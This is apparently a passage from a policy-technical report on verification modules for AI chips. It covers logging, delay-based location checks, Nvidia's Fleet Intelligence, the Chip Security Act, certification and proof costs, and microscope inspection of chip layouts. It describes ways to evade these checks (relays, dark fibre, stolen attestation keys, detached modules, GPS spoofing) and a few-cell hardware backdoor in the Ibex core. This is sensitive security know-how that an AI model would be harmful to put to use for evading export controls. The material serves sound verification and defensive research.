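Selective disclosure would let an operator prove one record without revealing the others. With the simple chain, the inspector needs every later record to recompute the chain up to the signed head. Hashing each record and chaining the hashes hides the contents, but a year's hashes still take about 17 MB. *Accountability of Things* (2023) identifies this weakness in hash chains and proposes proofs whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

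A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left. For a year of one-minute records, proving that one record is in the log takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A module that built the tree itself would need to keep up to 20 hashes in working memory instead of one. Each record would also need to be hashed with a random value. Otherwise, a reader could guess a short record, such as a percentage of chip use, and check the guess against its hash.

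Supporting several readers with different access rights would add the most code. The module could keep a separate chain for each reader, but it would have to protect each chain against rollback. *CACTI* (2020), a system that uses trusted hardware to spare web users from captchas, combines the heads of many chains in a Merkle tree, so a single counter protects them all.

If readers must not see each other's records, the module would also have to encrypt the records and manage a key for each reader. Earl Grey and Caliptra 2 already have AES, so this would add little hardware to either. The firmware would also have to check which reader may issue each command. MacDonald and colleagues cite a missing check of this kind among Caliptra's flaws. Giving every party the same records would avoid the need to separate readers.

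## Location checks: measuring distance by delay

A log can show what an AI chip did and when, but not where the chip was. Location matters if an agreement allows AI chips only in declared data centers, or if a state has promised not to pass its chips on to others. *5G CATS* (2026) describes timing a chip's replies to a distant server as the state of the art in location checks, though it proposes a rival method.

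### From delay to distance

The server sends the module a random number and starts a clock. The module signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates

d ≤ v × RTT ÷ 2,

where RTT is the round-trip time, v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have traveled, and d is the distance between the server and the module. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the signature in advance.

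Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 ms after the server's request comes from at most 1,000 km away. The server can't separate travel time from processing time, so each millisecond the module spends signing adds 100 km to this bound. A millisecond is 400,000 clock cycles at the 400 MHz reported for Caliptra 2.0.

A designer can avoid most of this loss by having the module and the server agree on a secret key beforehand. The module could then answer each number with a keyed hash, which is much quicker to compute than a signature. A hash that took 1,000 cycles at 400 MHz would add only 250 meters to the distance bound. Because the server would also hold the key, it could forge replies, so the module should sign a record of the exchange afterwards, when speed no longer matters.

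The distance limit based on fibre is safe only if no faster route exists. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 10 ms reply could come from 1,500 km away, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km. The vacuum figure is safe because no signal can travel faster.

The safe figure makes it harder to clear honest chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example with real network delays and a server in Osaka. The last column redoes the calculation for a vacuum:

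| Chip's location | One-way delay | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

The check rules out China as the Tokyo chip's location if it assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, but not if it assumes vacuum speed, because Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. Based on some experiments with real delays, IAPS expects the vacuum-speed check to fail honest chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time. The remedy is to put servers closer to the chips.

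A slow reply proves very little about how far away a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest host can add delay but can't reduce it below the signal's true travel time. Ordinary networks also add plenty of delay. According to IAPS, messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long as those between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A location check therefore works best as a pass or fail test, which a chip passes only if it answers within a set time.

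### The smallest version

On a chip that already has a root of trust, this check needs no new hardware. The server times the exchange. The inspecting state doesn't have to trust the host computer that carries the messages, because altering a message invalidates the signature and delaying one only loosens the bound on the chip's distance. Signing a fresh number is already part of attestation. For example, Intel's service for checking Nvidia GPUs uses a random number that can expire if Nvidia's servers are slow to respond.

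An anonymous design outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that most GPUs can't run the whole exchange, so the CPU runs it for them. The CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and must never be able to copy the GPU's key. IAPS thinks the security processors already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips could probably handle the GPU's part of the exchange after a firmware update.

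The module would still need some new code. These line counts are estimates and assume that the base already has code for hashing, signing and key exchange:

| Part | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Command that takes the number and returns a reply | 50–150 |
| Agreeing on a shared key and answering with a keyed hash | 150–350 |
| Signing the exchange in a format that can't pass for another report | 50–150 |
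| Limits on how often a server may ask, and a log entry | 50–150 |
| Total | 300–800 |

At 15 bytes per line, the ratio used for the logging code, this comes to 4.5 to 12 KB, about 2% to 5% of Caliptra 2.1's instruction memory. If slower replies were acceptable, a module might reuse its ordinary attestation command and need almost no new code.

The rest of the system is outside the module and consists of a small relay program on the host and a network of servers, usually called landmarks. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would cover the world, at $2,000 to $6,500 each per year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even at $6,500 each, $2.5 million would pay for about 385 landmarks, so the newer estimate seems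 to assume a much denser network or more expensive upkeep.

The landmarks' software is part of the trusted computing base, because a landmark that reports the wrong time invalidates the location claim. Each state could write and run its own landmark software, which is much easier than inspecting someone else's chip.

### Clocks, network ports and satellite receivers

A designer could also add hardware to the module. The sizes below are rough estimates, mostly scaled from Earl Grey's blocks:

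| Addition | Hardware | Code in the module | What it defends against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted clock | 10–20 kGE, plus oscillators | 200–400 lines | An operator who slows the clock to outlast a deadline |
| Network port | At least 45 kGE, plus about 280 kGE of memory | About 60 KB | Delays and faults in the host's software |
| Satellite receiver | About 27 kGE, plus a radio and an antenna | Not estimated | Loose bounds near a border |

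**Trusted clock.** A module that only responds to a landmark doesn't need to know the time. IAPS notes that it might need to if the chip itself enforced the rule, for example by shutting down after a week without a successful check. An operator could then delay the shutdown by slowing the clock.

To set its clock, the module would send a random number to a time server, which would sign the number together with the current time. If the module's own counter showed that the exchange took 50 ms, the true time would be at most 50 ms later than the signed time. Between settings, a clock with an oscillator that was off by 1% would drift 14 minutes a day but would still be accurate enough to enforce a deadline of a week. The signature is important because NTP, the usual protocol for setting computer clocks over the internet, has a history of abuse, according to IAPS.

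Earl Grey's always-on timer takes 9.9 kGE. Two timers on separate oscillators would let the module detect if one slowed down. They would take about 20 kGE, or less than 1% of Earl Grey's logic, not counting the oscillators, which are analog circuits. The clock would stop whenever the power failed, so a module without a battery would have to fetch the time again before letting the chip work.

It is better for the landmark to time the replies, even if the module has a trusted clock. If the module timed them, an operator could halve the apparent distance by running the module's clock at half speed.

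With its own network port, the module wouldn't need the host to carry its messages. The 45 kGE figure is the size of Earl Grey's serial host, and a real network controller would probably be larger. The code is a bigger problem. lwIP, an open-source network stack for small devices, takes around 40 KB, and a compact encryption library such as BearSSL takes about 20 KB. Together they would fill nearly a quarter of Caliptra 2.1's instruction memory. They might also need 50 KB of working memory, which would take about 280 kGE at the density of Earl Grey's SRAM.

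A network port on the module is probably not worth adding for a location check. The gain in security would be small, because the operator would still control the cable and could delay or block messages there. The module would also have to process network data on the same chip that holds its keys.

GPS is far more precise than timing, to within a few meters in good conditions, but a receiver can't verify where civilian GPS signals came from. IAPS cites one demonstration in which researchers faked the signals with about $200 of equipment, and another in which a team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. GPS reception is also poor inside data centers.

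Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now authenticates some of its signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, suggests using them for sites near borders. This requires an antenna outside the building. An operator could put the antenna at a permitted site and relay its signals to a chip elsewhere, so authenticated signals wouldn't prove where the chip is. The estimate of 27 kGE assumes twelve tracking circuits, each with 200 flip-flops and an equal area of logic, and leaves out the radio and the software that calculates the position.

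*5G CATS* instead uses the 5G phone network and builds enforcement into a dedicated chip. It argues that the closest earlier design, which used power lines, was exposed to noise and routing changes in the grid. Using this design between rival states adds another difficulty, because a company under the inspected state's control would normally own the phone network near the chip.

### How accurate the checks are

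*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* includes measurements on rented Nvidia GPUs. The method located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and a V100 to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so only the B200 result would be precise enough to distinguish the two cities.

Tests on ordinary computers reached similar accuracy. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study that achieved 100 km accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study that did about as well in the US with 450. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks were unusually well placed. Georgetown University's research center CSET puts the best case for AI chips at about 20 miles, or 32 km, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;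 Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald say someone has already built a rudimentary working version for Nvidia's H100.

Two techniques help explain the better figures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the first, which combines the distance limits from several landmarks, since the chip must be within all of them. The second is calibration. In the 2024 US study, landmarks first timed messages to each other and drew a curve of distance against delay, with about 95% of the results below it. The curve gives tighter limits than the speed of light, but it describes typical networks and doesn't set a physical limit. About 5% of the measured distances exceeded it, and an operator with an unusually fast connection could also have a chip farther away than the curve allows.

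### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a location check in 2025 as part of Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their own servers to monitor GPUs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the accuracy was comparable to that of other internet-based services. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation.

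On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but hasn't disclosed any penalties. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date.

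The US Congress may soon require something similar. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed early in December to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The defense bill had not yet passed, so the Act was not yet law.

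The Chip Security Act may not lead to delay checks. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment. Periodic on-site audits would count as one, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, but never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence suggests that basic tracking is feasible, but not that it would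 withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it.

These measures serve the exporting country, and the chips report to Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia to question it about its chips' verification functions. Under an agreement between rivals, each state would need its own landmarks and a way to confirm the chips' keys without relying on Nvidia.

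### Relays, stolen keys and chips that move

IAPS sorts cheaters by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. It puts the harder cases of treaty verification in the top category, where the opponent has large resources and doesn't mind getting caught.

The simplest way to cheat is to keep an ordinary computer near the landmark as a relay, forwarding each random number to a chip in a forbidden place. This fails because the message still has to travel to the chip and back, which takes at least 10 ms over fibre if the chip is 1,000 km from the landmark.

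Relays work better when the check uses a calibrated curve to convert delay to distance. The operator could lease dark fibre, meaning cable that carries no other traffic, and get faster replies than the curve predicts. IAPS estimates that a lease over the distance between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a government could easily afford. Using the speed of light in a vacuum instead removes this advantage but requires more landmarks near the chips.

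Operators can also add delay. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. That attack works when landmarks are used to estimate a computer's position. In a pass-or-fail test, delaying a reply can only make the chip fail.

Taking over the landmarks is more dangerous. In another study that IAPS cites, false reports from a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Some ways of combining measurements tolerate false reports from a few landmarks. An inspecting state would probably still want to guard its own landmarks, but they may have to be on the inspected state's territory to be useful. An embassy might be a suitable site.

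Timing offers no protection against stolen keys. An operator who extracts a module's private key can copy it to a computer next to the landmark, and that computer will answer almost instantly wherever the real chip is. Chuang and colleagues stole Intel's attestation keys cheaply, so the threat is realistic. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. They identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but telling honest GPUs apart is easier than resisting an operator who records a GPU's fingerprint and imitates it.

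If the module is a separate chip on the circuit board, the operator could also detach it, leave it running at the approved site with the key inside, and ship the AI chip elsewhere. Building the module into the same die as the AI chip prevents this. For existing chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an enclosure around both the AI chip and a mutually trusted processor, which could destroy the AI chip if anyone tampered with it. Developing the enclosure might take one to two years, and mass-producing and fitting it another year.

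Compute accounting could also help reveal that a module had been left behind without its AI chip. If the module signed its running total of compute together with each location reply, the total would stop rising, as if the chip had stopped working. The operator could feed the module false readings unless the sensor in the AI chip authenticated them with its own key.

Avellar and Grunewald note that the check reveals nothing while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because chips that aren't running can't answer. They suggest random return requests, in which the owner must send a specific chip to a nearby embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors can examine chips that are switched off, but a convincing copy can fool them. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with fake serial-number stickers. A replica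 would have failed a request to sign a random number.

The check also can't find undeclared chips or chips made without a module, because they have no registered key for a landmark to challenge.

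## Total size of a verification module and the effort of checking it

Adding the increments for compute accounting, logging and location checks to Caliptra 2.1 and Earl Grey gives a first estimate of a whole verification module's size, for a lean design and a full one. The lean design has 16 counters, keeps the chain head of a log that the operator stores, and signs a landmark's random number. The full design also classifies the AI chip's workloads and has its own network port and clock.

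The hardware sizes are the earlier estimates for each function, mostly made by scaling Earl Grey's blocks. Two of the firmware figures are new guesses, 200 to 500 lines for reading and totaling the counters and 2,000 to 5,000 lines for collecting workload data and running a classifier. The network figure comes from converting about 60 KB of compiled libraries to lines at 15 bytes per line, the ratio used for the logging code.

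| Part or design | Added logic (kGE) | Growth of Caliptra 2.1 | Growth of Earl Grey | Added code (lines) | Assumption that moves the figure most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and their connection | 54–213 | 3–13% | 2–9% | 200–500 | Whether the counters are on the module's own die |
| Chain head | about 0 | 0% | 0% | 700–1,600 | Whether the base already has fuses or flash |
| Signed reply | 0 | 0% | 0% | 300–800 | Whether the reply has to be fast |
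| Lean design | 54–213 | 3–13% | 2–9% | 1,200–2,900 | Where the counters are |
| Workload classifier | 332 | 20% | 15% | 2,000–5,000 | Whether the module classifies work or recomputes it |
| Network port | 45 | 3% | 2% | about 4,000 | How much of the network libraries it needs |
| Internal clock | 10–20 | 1% | under 1% | 200–400 | Whether it has one timer or two |
| Full design | 440–610 | 27–37% | 20–27% | 7,400–12,300 | Whether the module classifies work or recomputes it |

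The lean design would increase Caliptra 2.1 from about 1,640 thousand gates to 1,690–1,850 thousand, and Earl Grey from about 2,260 kGE of logic to 2,320–2,470 kGE. The full design would increase Caliptra to 2,080–2,250 thousand gates and Earl Grey to 2,700–2,870 kGE. If Microsoft's "gate" is larger than one GE, as seems likely, the percentages for Caliptra are too high. The totals leave out the buses that connect the new blocks, but these are small. In OpenTitan's synthesis report, the two crossbars that link all of Earl Grey's blocks take 54.6 kGE, about 2% of the logic.

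The full design adds much more memory than logic. The classifier's 1 MiB of memory and the network port's working memory take up about 6,100 kGE, more than three times the combined area of all the macros in Earl Grey's report. The full design would increase Earl Grey's counted area to about 2.6 times its present size.

Negotiators might also ask for a module much larger than the full design. Recomputing part of the AI chip's work, or encrypting the traffic between chips, would add 13 to 104 million GE.

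Firmware growth is harder to express as a percentage because the line count of the base firmware is unknown. Caliptra 2.1 has 256 KiB of instruction memory, which would hold about 17,500 lines at 15 bytes each. The lean design would use 7% to 17% of that space and the full design 42% to 70%. Caliptra's own firmware occupies part of the memory, so the full design would probably need more memory.

### Common Criteria fees and evaluation time

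CSEC, Sweden's certification body, charges 75,000 kronor for a certificate at EAL1, 100,000 at EAL2, 150,000 at EAL3 and 175,000 at EAL4 (*Charges and Fees*, 2025). Every applicant pays another 20,000, and 10,000 more if they claim that the product meets a protection profile. CSEC prices EAL5 and above case by case.

These fees cover only the agency's oversight, and the maker pays the laboratory separately. CSEC also lists an hourly rate of 1,060 kronor for some services. At that rate, the EAL4 fee would buy about 165 hours, or roughly four weeks of one certifier's time.

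Laboratory prices are rarely public. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture notes, gives $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for an EAL2 evaluation, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. These figures are probably old. At ten kronor to the dollar, CSEC's EAL4 charges come to about $19,500, or 3% to 7% of the EAL4 cost in the notes. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months* is a laboratory's advertisement for much faster work, probably on a simple product with its paperwork in order.

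CSEC would charge the same for both module designs at EAL4, because its prices depend on the level, but the laboratory would charge more for the larger one. UT Austin lists complexity among the factors that drive testing costs, so a reasonable guess is that evaluating the lean module would cost about $300,000 and the full one about $750,000. Both estimates include the base, since the laboratory has to evaluate the whole product.

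A distrustful state might want a level above EAL4. According to notes from UT Austin, developers must use formal methods to design a product for EAL5 or higher, and can't work backward from finished code to a formal model. A module built by adding functions to an existing base would have trouble meeting that rule. Also according to the notes, only the National Security Agency tests at those levels in the United States, so a rival state would have to rely on a US intelligence agency's evaluation.

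Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for certification at EAL6. By that rule, certifying the added code would cost $1.2 million to $2.9 million for the lean design and $7.4 million to $12.3 million for the full design. Certifying Caliptra's existing firmware could cost up to $17.5 million if it filled the instruction memory, so it might well cost more than either addition. The rule covers only software, and there is no equivalent for gates.

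Updates would widen the gap between the designs. Operators would keep looking for workloads that fool the classifier, so the full module would need new firmware more often than one that only counts. For a re-evaluation, CSEC charges the application fee again plus an amount for the work involved, up to the original fee. One firmware series for Infineon's SLB 9672 has received eight certificates in about five years. At CSEC's full EAL4 price, eight certificates would cost about 1.56 million kronor, or $156,000, excluding laboratory work.

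### Proving the firmware correct

A formal proof suits rival states because each can run the proof checker itself without trusting the other's laboratory. The best-documented example is the seL4 kernel. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by one of its developers, gives 8,500 lines of code, 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof, which took 11 person-years. The often-quoted figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof include reusable libraries and machine-generated proofs.

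Trustworthy Systems counts about 25 person-years in total for seL4, including design, documentation and research on new tools, and estimates that it could repeat the work in under 10. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) gives a total cost of under $400 per line, excluding one-off investments, or at most $3.4 million for the kernel. Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, cost between a third and half as much.

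Scaling these figures to a different program requires a rule for how proof length grows. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 proven statements from seL4 and two other large projects, with a total of about 215,000 lines of proof. They found that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Their earlier work found that effort grows in proportion to proof length.

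The intuitive reason is that a proof has to consider how each part of a program could disturb every other part. If the rule holds for whole programs, seL4 gives

E = 11 × (S ÷ 4,900)²,

where E is the effort in person-years and S is the number of lines of specification. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, found a strong relationship between the sizes of seL4's specifications and its code. Assuming seL4's ratio of 0.58 lines of specification per line of code gives the first and second rows below. The third row assumes instead that effort is simply proportional to code.

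| | Lean design | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (lines) | 700–1,700 | 4,300–7,100 |
| Effort if it grows with the square (person-years) | 0.2–1.3 | 8–23 |
| Effort if it is proportional to code (person-years) | 1.6–3.8 | 10–16 |
| Effort if the new code is entangled with the base (person-years) | 7–17 | 48–89 |

The square rule probably underestimates the proof effort for the lean design, because even a tiny proof takes some fixed amount of work. For SeKVM, a verified hypervisor with 1,700 lines of specification, the rule implies about 20,000 lines of proof, and its developers wrote 24,000. But CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has only 1,400 lines of specification and 95,000 lines of proof, seven times what the rule implies. Any single estimate in the table could easily be wrong by that much.

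The last row shows why it matters how the new functions connect to the old ones. It assumes that the base has 17,500 lines and that the proof must consider every interaction between old and new code. The extra effort is then

11 × ((B + I)² − B²) ÷ 8,500²,

where B is the base and I the increment, both in lines of code. If a designer could isolate the new code, most of this cost would disappear. The 2025 post by microkerneldude gives a simplified argument that splitting a program into k independent parts divides the effort by about k. It also says this doesn't work for seL4, where almost everything affects everything else. A verification module has better prospects, since counting, logging and replying to a landmark share little more than the signing key and a few stored values, and memory protection can keep them apart.

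The specification needs as much scrutiny as the proof. microkerneldude gives the example of a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be in order and of the right length. A function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. A verification module that always reported zero could likewise be proven correct if its specification required only that the signed total never decrease and that the signature be valid.

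The classifier is harder to verify, because nobody has an exact definition of "training a large model". A proof could show that the module runs a given classifier correctly, but not that the classifier recognises training. The full design's most important claim would therefore remain unproven even after 8 to 23 person-years of work.

Automation could reduce the effort. Ironclad's developers used an automated prover, and the system has 3,500 lines of specification and 33,000 lines of proof, where the formula gives about 84,000 lines of proof. microkerneldude suggests, with heavy caveats, that automated provers might save a factor of five, and in April 2025 saw almost no chance that they would soon handle a program as complex as seL4. That judgment concerned tools that search for proofs by themselves, not AI models that write proof scripts for an ordinary checker. Neither state would have to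 trust such a model, because the checker would reject any false step. The states would still have to read the specification and agree on it, and the lean design's specification is less than half as long as the full design's.

None of these figures covers the circuit. A proof about firmware assumes that the processor executes each instruction as documented.

### Comparing the chip with its layout

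A 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues is the main public test of whether microscope images can show that a chip matches its layout. One team altered the layouts of four chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. Another team tried to find the alterations by comparing images of the finished chips with the layouts. The chips contained several hundred thousand standard cells, and the team took thousands of images, according to the trade publication All About Circuits.

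Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images with a new method. They located the vias in each cell, which are small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to get a clean pattern. Their software then flags a cell if some other type's pattern fits it better than the type in the layout. Both methods had to find six swapped cells on each chip:

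| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every swap but did badly on false alarms at 65 nanometers, where the software misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together because they fail for different reasons.

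At 28 nanometers, the analysis took roughly 27 hours on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review. This excludes preparing and imaging the chip, which require expensive equipment and many hours of operators' time.

These results support a rough estimate for the two designs. The estimate starts from the Caliptra 2.0 core, which has a published cell count, and assumes 2.5 GE per cell, 300,000 cells on the 28-nanometer test chip, and five minutes for an analyst to clear each false alarm.

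| | Cells | False alarms per chip | Analyst hours per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 2.0 core | 1,560,000 | about 470 | 39 |
| Lean addition | 22,000–85,000 | 7–26 | 0.5–2 |
| Full addition, without memory | 180,000–240,000 | 53–74 | 4–6 |

The base accounts for most of the work in either design. The total also depends on how many chips inspectors open, and because opening a chip destroys it, they can only examine a sample. If a cheating maker had altered 10% of its chips, inspectors would need to open 44 to have a 99% chance of catching at least one altered chip, and if it had altered 1%, they would need to open 459. For Caliptra with the lean addition, this would take roughly 1,800 analyst hours (about one person-year) in the first case and 19,000 (about ten person-years) in the second. The hours could be lower if the same harmless cells triggered alarms on every chip.

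Dorschel and colleagues found that cells looked more alike at 28 nanometers than at the larger sizes, even after they averaged out the noise in the images, and they expect the trend to continue at smaller sizes. AI chips use much smaller features than any chip in the experiment, so a module on its own chip in an older process would be easier to inspect than one built into the AI chip. But an operator could detach a separate module from its AI chip or tap the wires between them.

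Both studies also assume that the original layout contains no backdoor and that tampering happens on the way to the factory or inside it. In an AI agreement, the designer might have put a backdoor in the layout itself, and a chip that matched the layout perfectly would then still contain it. Images from the back of the chip also don't show the upper layers of wiring, where a maker could redirect a signal without changing any cell.

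### Size as a measure of risk

A harmful change can be very small. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the processor core that Earl Grey uses. They replaced two cells in the 28-nanometer version and three in the 65-nanometer version with cells of the opposite function. The altered core treats every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read keys or change the code that checks firmware. The researchers tested the designs in simulation but didn't manufacture them.

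The swaps used pairs of cells that look the same, or nearly the same, in the microscope images. The 28-nanometer library has five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries have one each. Most of the five pairs consist of a buffer and an inverter, which have opposite outputs. No wires had to move, so an image comparison would probably miss the change.

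A two-cell backdoor in the Caliptra core, which has 1.56 million cells, would account for one cell in every 780,000. In Earl Grey, an attacker would have to make the same change in both copies of Ibex, which would still take only four cells. The backdoor would be equally serious in a lean or a full module. It would be in the base, so an inspector who looked only at the new functions would miss it.

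Memory is easier to check than its size suggests. The full design's memory takes up 10 to 14 times as much area as its added logic, but software can compare each cell in an array with its neighbors without any information about the rest of the design. An inspector would need to spend more time on the irregular circuits at the edges of the array, which select rows and read out values.

Gate counts also miss what a function exposes to the outside and what it remembers:

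| Part | Added logic (kGE) | New input from outside | What it must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 54–213 | Readings from the AI chip | Running total, number of restarts |
| Chain head | about 0 | A saved head, if the host stores it | The head and a counter that can't decrease |
| Signed reply | 0 | One random number of fixed length | A key shared with the landmark |
| Workload classifier | 332 | About 10 KB a second describing the chip's programs | The classifier and its version |
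| Network port | 45 | Any packet that reaches the cable | The state of each connection |
| Internal clock | 10–20 | Signed time messages | The time, until the power fails |

The network port would add less than half as much logic as Earl Grey's AES block, but an attacker could send it any data. The Caliptra flaw disclosed in August 2026 also came from a new input, the firmware staging area outside the core. The chain head adds almost no gates but needs careful code to survive power cuts.

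The length of the specification is probably a better guide to how hard firmware is to check, since a specification describes what the code must do in every situation. But CertiKOS and SeKVM have specifications of similar length, and one needed four times as much proof as the other. An inspecting state could use a short list of figures for each function, such as gates, lines of code, lines of specification, types of external input and items of persistent state, and ask for a justification when any of them increases.

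Size can still be defended as a measure because a design with fewer gates leaves less to search. An inspector who doesn't know where a backdoor is has to look everywhere, and the number of false alarms rises with the number of cells. A larger design also has more places where inverting one signal would help an attacker, such as the output of a signature check or a permission check.

This reply is strongest for the most careful methods, which are too slow for a large circuit. Dorschel and colleagues note that some microscope techniques can reveal differences in the doping of the silicon, which might distinguish cells that otherwise look the same, but they expect uniformly good images of this kind to be costly across a whole chip. An inspector might be able to take such images of 22,000 cells but not of 1.5 million.

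Part of the problem is easier to prevent at the design stage. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five 28-nanometer pairs that look identical. This increased the Ibex design's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A factory could still insert a banned cell, but that cell would no longer look like the one it replaced. An agreement could require every module to exclude these cells, and each state could check the netlist for them with a simple script.

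The search argument is also a reason to trim the base before considering small additions. Leaving out Earl Grey's input and output blocks, few of which a module inside an AI chip needs, would save more than the whole lean design adds. Leaving out the full design's network port would save only about 45 kGE but would remove the function that accepts the widest range of data from outside.
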